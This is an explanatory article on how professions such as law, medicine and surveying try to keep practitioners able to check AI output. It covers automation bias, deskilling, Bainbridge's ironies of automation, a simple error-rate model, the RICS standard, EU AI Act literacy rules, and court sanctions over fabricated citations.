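# Professional competence standards for AI use, and how practitioners can stay able to check machine output

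## What it takes to check a machine's work

Doctors, lawyers, surveyors and airline pilots belong to professions that decide who may practise and hold those people answerable for their work. They now often sign work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has drafted or decided. A radiologist may report on a scan that software has already marked, and a lawyer may file a brief that a chatbot wrote. This is safe only to the extent that the practitioner notices when the machine is wrong. Checking means deciding whether a machine's output is right before relying on it, and people can lose the ability to do this or never acquire it.

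Professions can try to protect practitioners' ability to check a machine's work in four ways. They can require training in how AI systems work and where they fail. They can rely on the general duty of competence that already binds every practitioner, and leave the method to the individual. They can require regular practice and testing without AI. Or they can depend less on the individual and build checks into the system, such as software that looks up every citation in a legal brief. The choice depends largely on whether working with AI erodes skill, whether a person needs that skill to spot a machine's error, and whether training helps.

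### How professions assure competence

Professional bodies set or enforce standards of entry, conduct and training. Some are statutory regulators, such as the General Medical Council, which keeps the register of doctors in the United Kingdom. Others are membership bodies, such as the American Bar Association (ABA), which publishes model rules and ethics opinions but does not license lawyers; the individual states do. A competence standard states what a practitioner must know or be able to do to practise.

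The entry examination is the hardest test most practitioners ever take. American lawyers take a bar examination, and American doctors take a series of licensing examinations alongside years of supervised work. Continuing education then requires practitioners to log courses or other learning, often for a set number of hours a year, but it records attendance and seldom measures what they can do. Periodic reassessment varies most between professions. Airline pilots return to the simulator at fixed intervals and must fly to a set standard. British doctors revalidate every five years through appraisals and collected evidence about their practice, without an examination. Most lawyers never take another test of legal skill after they qualify.

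Discipline comes only after something has gone wrong, as when a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief in May 2026 that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had used Claude, a chatbot, and the judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI-assisted practice, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The person who engaged the author can also face discipline. In an English case about false citations, the court had no reason to suspect that a solicitor had deliberately misled it, but it still referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales. The referral covered the steps taken to check the barrister's competence and experience (Edge, 2025).

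Discipline is limited as a safeguard because it starts only after somebody else, usually a judge or an opponent, has found the error. Of the four instruments, only reassessment could show whether a practitioner can still do the work unaided after five years of using a machine, and few professions use it for that.

### Who checks AI output today

The High Court in London held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* summarises the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 as similarly requiring lawyers to review the output, including analysis and citations, and correct its errors before submitting anything.

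The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which the court found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, in which a Swedish breast screening programme randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, where two readers examine each one. Across 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 with the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Readers and machines together can therefore do better than readers alone. Sánchez also cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes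 in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist's reading and met its targets.

Accountability has not kept up with changes in the work. Sánchez observes that the licensed clinician is clearly responsible for unaided clinical reasoning, whereas responsibility for a decision made with software is spread across the software's developer, the institution that deploys it and the person who uses it.

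### Two ways of checking

Some machine output can be checked against an outside record. In 2026 a magistrate judge in New York fined a lawyer $2,500 for two briefs with invented citations. The lawyer said she usually cross-checked every citation by hand, but the judge did not believe she had done so here, because such a check "would have instantly shown" that the citations were fake or inaccurate (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who has collected about 1,600 court documents with AI fabrications and similar faults, explained to The Straits Times why lawyers can only check citations by looking them up: no lawyer knows all past cases, and an invented citation has the same format as a real one. Expertise therefore adds little to this kind of check, which a clerk or a database can do.

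No such record exists for the radiologist who has to decide whether a shadow is a tumour. A biopsy may settle the question later, and some missed cancers are found between screening rounds, but the radiologist has to decide whether to recall the patient before then. The only check available is to compare the machine's mark with a reading of the image. Sánchez describes a good and a bad way of doing this. In the good one, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In the bad one, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when the two disagree. He presents these as two ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two types of clinician.

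Much professional work needs both kinds of check. The New York magistrate judge counted only wholly invented citations. He left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had got entirely wrong, although he thought those might deserve sanctions too. A search can show that a case exists, but someone who understands the law has to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument. Under the ABA opinion, lawyers should also notice when a draft omits a controlling authority. An omitted case leaves no citation to look up, so the lawyer has to know, or at least suspect, that something is missing.

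The right safeguard depends on what kind of check the work needs. The lawyer in the trademark case could have found the 14 fictitious cases by looking them up, without being a better lawyer. Three rounds of AI review were no substitute for checking an outside record. Where the check rests on judgement, it is at least plausible that the practitioner needs much the same skill as for doing the task unaided, though how far that holds is an empirical question.

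### How checking goes wrong

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistakes, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

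*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants used prescribing software. They made omission errors when the software gave no alert and they overlooked a dangerous prescription, and commission errors when they acted on an alert that was clinically wrong. The absence of an alert is therefore also an output that can be wrong.

People may make commission errors because they act before looking at the other evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. More time, or a prompt to look, could help in the first case but would do little in the second. Having accurate information available does not always prevent these errors. In one of Skitka's experiments, students performed a simulated flying task with an aid they knew to be fallible and gauges they knew to be accurate. On average, they still followed nearly four of the six directives that the gauges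 contradicted.

Complacency is the related habit of monitoring too little because the system usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over, conditions found on many hospital wards.

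Bias and complacency can affect a practitioner whose skill is intact. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines three terms for problems with the skill itself, as they apply to medicine. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill as a trainee because the machine did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or belief from faulty machine output.

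A deskilled doctor may recover the lost skill with a period of practice. A never-skilled doctor has to learn it from the beginning, possibly under supervisors who also trained with the machine. Mis-skilling may be the hardest for the practitioner to detect, because someone who has learned the machine's mistake will take its agreement as confirmation. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, illustrates how never-skilling could happen with an intern psychologist who diagnoses on the system's recommendation, without thoroughly examining the client, and so gets no practice in forming a diagnosis. This is a conjecture about psychology, drawn largely from other fields. Even in medicine, the evidence that AI use erodes skill is limited, and the best-known finding, a fall in doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths during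 colonoscopy, comes from a single before-and-after study.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation undermines the person who supervises it is much older than chatbots. The classic statement of it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

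Taking over from a machine requires skills that the operator used to practise every day. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is used less often. Bainbridge adds that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on whether it was effective, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the remedy is likely to be unusual, so he needs more skill than normal even though his own skills have declined.

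An operator who steps in suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, so he has to act on minimal information. Operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways the worse job, even though it looks easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

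The operator is expected to judge whether the plant's computer is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than he does. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because if human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why the operator's should prevail when he and the computer disagree.

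In 1983, former manual operators were supervising the automated plants. Bainbridge noted a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She was describing never-skilling long before AI entered medical training. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a human to intervene and so give their operators little practice.

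She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies for solving problems. She also wanted designers to make automatic systems fail obviously. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, she argued, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

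The paper reports no experiment, and parts of it transfer poorly to a law office or a clinic. A lawyer who checks a brief needs no fine motor control and may have hours to do it. Bainbridge concluded that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A radiologist who examines one image after another is doing something more active than watching a dial that hardly moves. The paper's account of knowledge transfers best, which holds that knowledge needs use and feedback to develop, and frequent use to stay easy to recall. The question of whose answer should prevail also transfers, and part of that question is numerical.

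### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Checking a machine's output can do harm as well as good, because the practitioner may reject output that is correct. Let e be the machine's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let h be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the practitioner identifies as wrong. Let f be the false overrule rate, the share of correct outputs that the practitioner rejects.

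With no check, a share e of all cases ends in error. With a check, two groups of errors remain: wrong outputs that the practitioner missed, e·(1−h), and correct outputs that the practitioner spoiled, (1−e)·f. The check reduces total errors only if

e·h > (1−e)·f

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added. Here are the results for 1,000 cases, with f fixed at 2%.

| Machine error rate (e) | Catch rate (h) | Errors with no check | Machine errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors with a check |
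|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |

At an error rate of 5%, the practitioner has to catch at least 38% of the machine's errors to break even. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, whether through lost skill or complacency, checking introduces more errors than it removes. At an error rate of 1%, the same practitioner does more harm than good at any catch rate. Even someone who caught all ten errors in 1,000 outputs would wrongly overrule about 20 correct ones. To be useful at a catch rate of 60%, this practitioner would have to bring the false overrule rate below about 0.6%.

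The better the machine, the more a checker needs restraint in overruling it as well as skill in spotting its errors. Suppose a practitioner who is wrong in 10% of cases when working alone always prefers his own answer to that of a machine with a 5% error rate. Over 1,000 cases, he will make 100 errors, where the machine alone would have made 50. He can improve on the machine only if he can tell which of their disagreements he is likely to be right about. This is a milder form of Bainbridge's impossible task, difficult but possible if the person and the machine tend to make mistakes in different cases.

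Checks against an outside record largely avoid the problem because f is close to zero. Anyone who had looked up all 60 citations in the trademark brief would have found the 14 invented cases and rejected few, if any, of the 46 real ones. When f is zero, any catch rate above zero reduces errors, and the only remaining objection is the time the checks take.

In practice, the three quantities also affect one another. Research on complacency suggests that as a machine becomes more reliable, the people who check it catch a smaller share of its errors. An estimate of h from a test with many planted errors may therefore be too high for a system that rarely fails.

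The formula assumes that practitioners fix the errors they catch. The Louisiana lawyer is a counterexample. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. If practitioners fix only a share r of the errors they catch, the left side shrinks to e·h·r.

It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which they seldom are. If missing a machine error does k times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the condition becomes k·e·h > (1−e)·f, and the third case in the table turns from a loss into a gain once k exceeds 3.3. Breast screening relies on this kind of imbalance. In the interim analysis of MASAI that Sánchez reports, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and gave about 15 false positives. Recalling nobody would have produced fewer errors, but screening programmes accept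 the false positives because a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall.

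## The case for compulsory training in the limits of AI

Supporters of compulsory training want practitioners to learn where AI tends to fail before they sign off on its output. They expect this to help practitioners catch a larger share of the errors, and they base their case on four claims about how the professions use AI today.

Practitioners already use AI, some without knowing it. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates its members and their firms, gave this as a reason for acting. It wrote in its *Basis for conclusions, 1st edition* (2025) that AI is increasingly involved in surveying work "both knowingly and unknowingly". A surveyor may use an ordinary valuation package without knowing that it has an AI component, and would then have no reason to sign up for a course about it.

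AI systems also make mistakes that practitioners have not learned to expect from people. Supervisors know roughly where trainees go wrong because they were once trainees themselves, but that experience is little help with software. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, gives the example of a system that mistakes an odd reflection of light for a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer, and so leads the doctor to treat healthy tissue. Similarly, AI can invent a legal case and give it a plausible citation, which few trainee lawyers would do.

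Knowledge of these failures is patchy. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) concede that RICS members' knowledge of AI is "uneven" in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, the standard they wrote for RICS. Mori and colleagues found no standardised training for AI in endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. Neither statement includes a count of who has taken a voluntary course, so the claim that few practitioners do so remains an impression.

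Finally, supporters argue that only a professional body can reach every licence holder. Employers train their own staff, which leaves out sole practitioners. Voluntary courses may attract mainly people who already suspect they need them.

Even if all four claims hold, the case also requires that people catch more machine errors after a course about them, which only trials can show.

### What surveyors must now do

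According to *A new era for surveyors* (Cusack and Everett, 2025), RICS released its standard on 10 September 2025. The standard has bound members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. RICS considers its professional standards when deciding whether a member has acted with reasonable competence, and it expects judges to do the same.

The standard covers AI output that has a "material impact" on a surveying service. Examples are a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. A surveyor or firm that decides its use of AI will have such an impact must record the decision and the reasons for it.

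Members who use AI to deliver surveying services must have a basic understanding of four things:

- the types of AI system, how they work, their limitations and the ways they fail
- the risk of erroneous output
- the inherent risk of bias
- how the systems use data, and the risks this creates.

RICS makes this training a duty of firms but prescribes no syllabus, number of hours or examination. Each firm must have a written policy setting out the training it expects everyone who buys or uses AI to complete at least once a year. Staff with access to confidential data also need annual training in the privacy risks.

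Most of the remaining duties concern paperwork. Before using an AI system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, considering the alternatives and the consequences of an error. It must keep a register of its AI systems that records each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also keep a risk register that covers bias, erroneous outputs, gaps in the firm's knowledge of the system, and what happens to the data the firm enters. The people who decide how the firm uses AI must update the risk register at least every quarter.

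A firm that buys a system must question the supplier in writing. The minimum list of questions includes the system's environmental impact, the quality of its training data and the supplier's liability, but not the system's measured error rate. The firm must record how far anyone has tested the system for its purpose, but it could complete the minimum enquiries without learning how often the system is wrong. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm must record the missing information in its risk register and may then go ahead.

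The clause on reliability deals most directly with checking. It requires surveyors to use professional judgement, which Pullinger and Rowlands define as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism, to decide whether an output is reliable. They must record the decision in writing, along with their assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, what could reduce that concern, and a conclusion on whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named and appropriately qualified surveyor must write or supervise this record and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output is not fit for use, the client must receive that conclusion in writing.

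This is more demanding than a course because a particular person has to think about a particular output and leave evidence that a disciplinary panel can read later. However, the surveyor does not have to form a view before seeing the machine's answer, so someone already anchored to that answer can still produce a complete record. Bainbridge's warning about log-keeping also applies, since people can fill in a form without taking in what they write.

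Firms that produce outputs in bulk need not write a decision for each one. They must examine random samples at regular intervals, but RICS sets no sample size. Suppose a valuation tool is wrong in 1% of cases and a firm samples 50 valuations. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is about 40%. If the surveyor catches 60% of errors, the chance that the firm notices one falls to about 26%. A small sample will therefore often miss rare errors, although it can reveal a tool that fails often.

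Before using AI, surveyors must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it, and whether and how the client can opt out. On request, a firm must also explain the system's limitations and the decisions the firm made about reliability. A firm would find this hard if its surveyors did not understand the tool, so the requirement gives it a practical reason to train them.

### What the European Union left of its literacy duty

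The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its training duty on two kinds of organisation. Providers develop AI systems or put their names to them, and deployers, such as hospitals and law firms, use them professionally. Article 4 originally required both to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed this in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which the system is used, and the people on whom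 it is used. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

The duty therefore survives, but in a weaker form. If an accountancy firm gave its staff an hour's webinar and they learned nothing, an authority could ask under the old wording whether they had reached a sufficient level. Under the new wording, the firm can answer that it took measures, and the argument would be about whether those measures suited its staff.

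In a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the lawmakers accepted that literacy was "crucial", but concluded from stakeholders' experience that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the duty's survival and called the change pragmatic. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

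Even the original duty set few rules about method. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which predates the Omnibus, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. The Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* added that copying other organisations' training practices from the Commission's online collection would not create a presumption of compliance. According to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a commercial guide, the Commission recommends keeping an internal record of the training as proof. Such a record shows what the organisation offered and who took part.

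The Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26(2) requires deployers of these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer obligations 2026* argues that no organisation can do this without first giving its staff basic AI literacy. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

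These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that they have been postponed. For the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, the start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, a group that included medical devices in the 2024 text, it has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. A law firm that uses a chatbot for research would generally fall outside the high-risk rules, so Article 4 is likely to be its only training duty under the Act.

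### The endoscopists' curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has gone further than RICS in describing what a practitioner should learn. A 25-member task force searched for evidence on training, found no prospective studies, and wrote six statements from expert opinion. In an anonymous vote in February 2025, each statement won 90% to 99% support in the first round, above the 80% needed for consensus.

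The first statement is that endoscopists need basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI. The next two are that they should have a basic understanding of AI, and that programmes should combine this with practical training on approved systems. Mori and colleagues suspect that experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory. They also want endoscopists to know the biases that affect people who work with AI, and to train so that they don't rely on it exclusively.

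Besides automation bias, people who use AI are prone to algorithm aversion and conservatism bias. In algorithm aversion, a user sees the system make a mistake and afterwards disregards it even when it is right. Conservatism bias leads people to hold on to an established belief when new information contradicts it. Automation bias makes users catch fewer of the system's errors, while the other two can make them overrule it more often when it is right. A course that only warned about over-reliance would therefore address only the first of these problems.

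Under the sixth statement, departments should monitor their results before, during and after they introduce AI, and consider withdrawing the system if the results are bad. One measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Mori and colleagues add that a period without AI might be necessary to show how the system has affected the doctors' own ability. Neither RICS nor the AI Act's literacy duty requires such a test for deskilling.

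The curriculum acknowledges that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, has addressed training in how people interact with AI, and that there is no established way to eliminate the biases. It could not define the minimum technical knowledge an endoscopist needs, or recommend when trainees should first use AI. It also proposes that medical societies develop the teaching in partnership with industry. Suppliers know their systems best, but they have a commercial reason to play down the limits. Several of the curriculum's authors, including the lead author, have received fees from makers of endoscopic equipment.

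Nobody has to follow the curriculum unless a hospital or a national regulator adopts it. ESGE calls its position statements an educational device and states that they "are not rules".

### Singapore's courses and California's proposal

Singapore is trying to reach whole professions by making AI training cheap and practical. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, is extending a programme that has moved more than 24,300 people into technical jobs since 2016. People Matters reports that it will cover non-technical workers, such as lawyers and accountants, for the first time. The agency has also launched two programmes for lawyers, called AIxLegal. The Singapore Corporate Counsel Association's *Singapore Lawyers Can Now Get AI Training as 2,000 Tech Opportunities Open* reports that the Singapore Academy of Law teaches practising lawyers to use AI for research, drafting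 and case analysis, while the training for company lawyers concentrates on contracts and document management.

Accountants who work in Singapore and are citizens or permanent residents will take their course for free. The Accountant reports that the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) has committed S$1 million to the course and expects it to reach a sector of 120,000 people.

These courses mainly aim to help people use AI productively. Tan and Oh (2026), in *Why Singapore's white-collar AI training drive is starting with law and accounting*, report hopes that AI literacy will ease a shortage of accountants and slow the loss of lawyers from the profession. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Dai Bieu Nhan Dan, participants will also learn about responsible use and data governance, and the minister in charge has stressed that people need knowledge of their field to assess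 what AI produces. ISCA's chief executive similarly told The Straits Times that accountants increasingly need to "evaluate technologies critically", in an interview also published in The Star's *AI poised to reshape accounting* (2026). It is unclear how much time the courses give to finding errors. ISCA has told its members that "AI fluency is no longer optional", but the programme offers training rather than requiring it.

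California has considered requiring AI training earlier, in law school. In March 2026 the State Bar's Committee of Bar Examiners discussed adding "the competent use, capabilities and limitations of technology and artificial intelligence" (quoted in ABA Journal's *California considers mandatory AI training for law students*) to the six credits of practical training that students at the schools concerned must complete. Staff also recommended adding AI to the compulsory course on professional responsibility. The committee could formally consider the change from April.

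The Law Reporters' *California State Weighs Rule to Make AI Training Mandatory in Law Schools* (2026) describes California as apparently the first jurisdiction to consider requiring AI training for law students. The proposal would cover 25 state-accredited or unaccredited law schools, but not the 17 in California that the American Bar Association accredits, although graduates of all of them can sit the state's bar examination. It would not require anything of lawyers already in practice.

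The State Bar surveyed the deans of the 25 schools. Of those who answered, 89% agreed that law students should receive training in AI, but only 45% thought the bar should require courses on it, and 56% thought their own curriculum was already adequate. The deans have an interest in controlling their curricula, but their answers still show that support for training does not always extend to a mandate.

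California's State Bar consulted until 4 May 2026 on a rule that would make practising lawyers check every AI output (LawSites, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). The state legislature then unanimously passed a bill on the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators and sent it to the governor (Sawicki, *Calif. Bill Regulating Atty AI Use Heads To Newsom's Desk*, 2026).

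### Attendance, knowledge and performance

A training rule can require people to attend a course, know something, or show that they can do something. Existing measures combine these requirements in different ways.

| Measure | Who must act | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard | Surveyors who use AI, and their firms | Basic knowledge, annual training, written decisions on reliability | Binding since March 2026 |
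| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply or use AI | Measures to support staff literacy, with no guaranteed level | Binding, weakened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ESGE curriculum | Endoscopists and their departments | Basic skill, knowledge, hands-on training, monitoring of results | Advisory |
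| Singapore programmes | Nobody | Practical courses for those who want them | Voluntary |
| California proposal | 25 law schools | AI content in compulsory practical training | Under discussion in March 2026 |

None of these measures requires practitioners to show that they can find an error in a machine's output. RICS requires knowledge but does not test it. The written decisions it requires concern real outputs, and no one knows the correct answer at the time, so a confident but mistaken decision looks much like a correct one. ESGE's detection rates measure the combined performance of the doctor and the machine. A high rate could come from an excellent machine and a passive doctor, which is why the period without AI matters.

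Unlike a certificate of attendance, a direct test would show how many errors practitioners catch and how many correct outputs they reject when they check a set of machine outputs containing known errors.

### Whether a course changes what people catch

The critics' main objection is that knowing a machine's limits and noticing its errors are different abilities. The students in Skitka's flying task already knew what a course on their aid's limits would have taught them, but they still mostly followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

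A course can also do harm if it makes people too suspicious of correct outputs. Suppose a practitioner checks 1,000 outputs from a machine with an error rate of 5%. If a course raises the share of errors he catches from 50% to 60%, he removes five more errors. If it also raises the share of correct outputs he wrongly overrules from 2% to 3%, he spoils nine or ten more of them, so his work contains more errors than it did before the course. A regulator that measured only the share of errors caught would record the course as a success.

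Supporters can reply that they never proposed training as the only safeguard. ESGE combines it with basic skill and the monitoring of results, and RICS combines it with a named surveyor's written judgement. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* says that a surveyor must use judgement to frame the work at the start and must take responsibility for the result, because an AI system can do neither. On this view, training gives practitioners a baseline that the other duties depend on. It also makes discipline fairer and simpler, because a practitioner who has taken the course cannot claim not to have known that a chatbot could invent a case.

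This reply is convincing for errors that come from ignorance. An hour's instruction could have taught the lawyer in the New York trademark case to look up his citations himself. When a practitioner can check the output against a source, he mainly needs to know that he must do so, and a course can plausibly teach that. It is much less clear that a lecture would help a radiologist who already knows the software can miss tumours and has to decide whether it has missed one in a particular image.

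Compulsion also burdens small firms. European lawmakers thought that burden heavy enough to justify weakening Article 4, and a surveyor who works alone must now keep much the same registers as a large practice. Supporters can answer that a wrong valuation harms a small firm's client just as much. That is a good reason to require everyone to understand AI's limits, but it doesn't necessarily justify requiring the same paperwork from every firm.

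### Keeping the content current

A course on AI can go out of date within a year or two. One that focused on invented citations would not prepare a lawyer for a tool that cites real cases but misstates what they decided. A practitioner with an old certificate may even be worse off than one with none, if it makes him confident that he can catch mistakes when he only learned to spot ones his current tool no longer makes.

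*New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) explains that RICS's conduct standard sets requirements without technical detail, and that RICS will review it regularly. Leaving out the detail helps the standard stay current, because a duty to understand how a system fails still applies when the system changes. However, the standard does not explain to surveyors how any particular valuation tool fails, so the firm has to find that out, partly from a supplier that may not answer.

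Annual training helps only if the course changes as fast as the tools do. A firm that trains its surveyors in March and replaces its valuation software in April could meet the annual minimum and still leave them trained on the wrong product for eleven months. ESGE prefers practical training on approved systems, which suggests that a better trigger would be a new tool or a substantial update. That would keep the training relevant, but its cost would rise each time a supplier changed the product.

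## The case for relying on the general duty of competence

A general duty of competence doesn't list skills for particular technologies, so it has no list to go out of date. Practitioners already answer for everything they sign, whether it came from a trainee, a textbook or a chatbot, and several regulators think that is enough. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's state bar association, told lawyers that their core duty "remains unchanged" and that they should treat an AI-generated document as they would a draft from a clerk on their first day.

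Supporters of this view also point out that what practitioners need to know depends on their work. A conveyancer who uses software to summarise leases will encounter different errors from a barrister who uses it to find cases, and a course general enough for both may not teach either of them much.

Supporters of relying on the general duty also think fear of the consequences motivates practitioners better than a quota of course hours, since few people have lost a career for not paying attention in a course. In March 2026 a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with thirty years' experience announced his resignation after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations, according to National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026).

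British regulators mostly lean towards this approach. *AI accountability in professional services* (McArdle and Benz, 2026) describes both the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) as starting from existing duties. The Financial Reporting Council has given audit firms more detailed guidance on AI but leaves them responsible for the result. The RICS standard is at the prescriptive end of the range.

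### What American lawyers must understand and check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the ordinary rule on competence to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do, and keep it current as the tool changes. They do not have to be experts, and they can learn by reading, taking a course or asking someone who knows. The opinion sets no minimum training hours and no test, but it calls for managers to make sure their staff are trained in the tools they use.

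Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion as saying that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". A lawyer who asks a tool for ideas may need to check less than one who takes a legal argument from it. The opinion's most useful example is a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large set of contracts. He need not read them all if he has already read a smaller sample himself and found the tool's summaries of it accurate.

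The opinion does not state how large the sample should be. A lawyer who checks 30 summaries and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the tool's error rate is below about 10%. In a set of 1,000 contracts, that could still mean nearly 100 bad summaries. Whether this is tolerable depends on how the client wants to use the summaries, and a general duty leaves that kind of question to the lawyer.

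Courts have since been much less flexible about citations. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change requiring filings to confirm that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

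ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that courts have also begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings, and that in at least two cases judges refused those lawyers fees or other relief.

None of these additions requires a course, but they suggest that the general duty was not specific enough, since judges and rule-makers have had to spell out a check that competent lawyers were already supposed to make.

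### The Ayinde judgment

The leading English case began as a housing dispute. Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. A pupil barrister, a trainee, drafted his claim for the Haringey Law Centre, a charity. She cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to provide accommodation during a review, although the statute only allows it to do so.

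The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times and did not get them. Instead, she drafted a reply, which the centre sent after changing only the pronouns. The reply called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and expressed hope that the council was not using them to avoid "really serious legal research".

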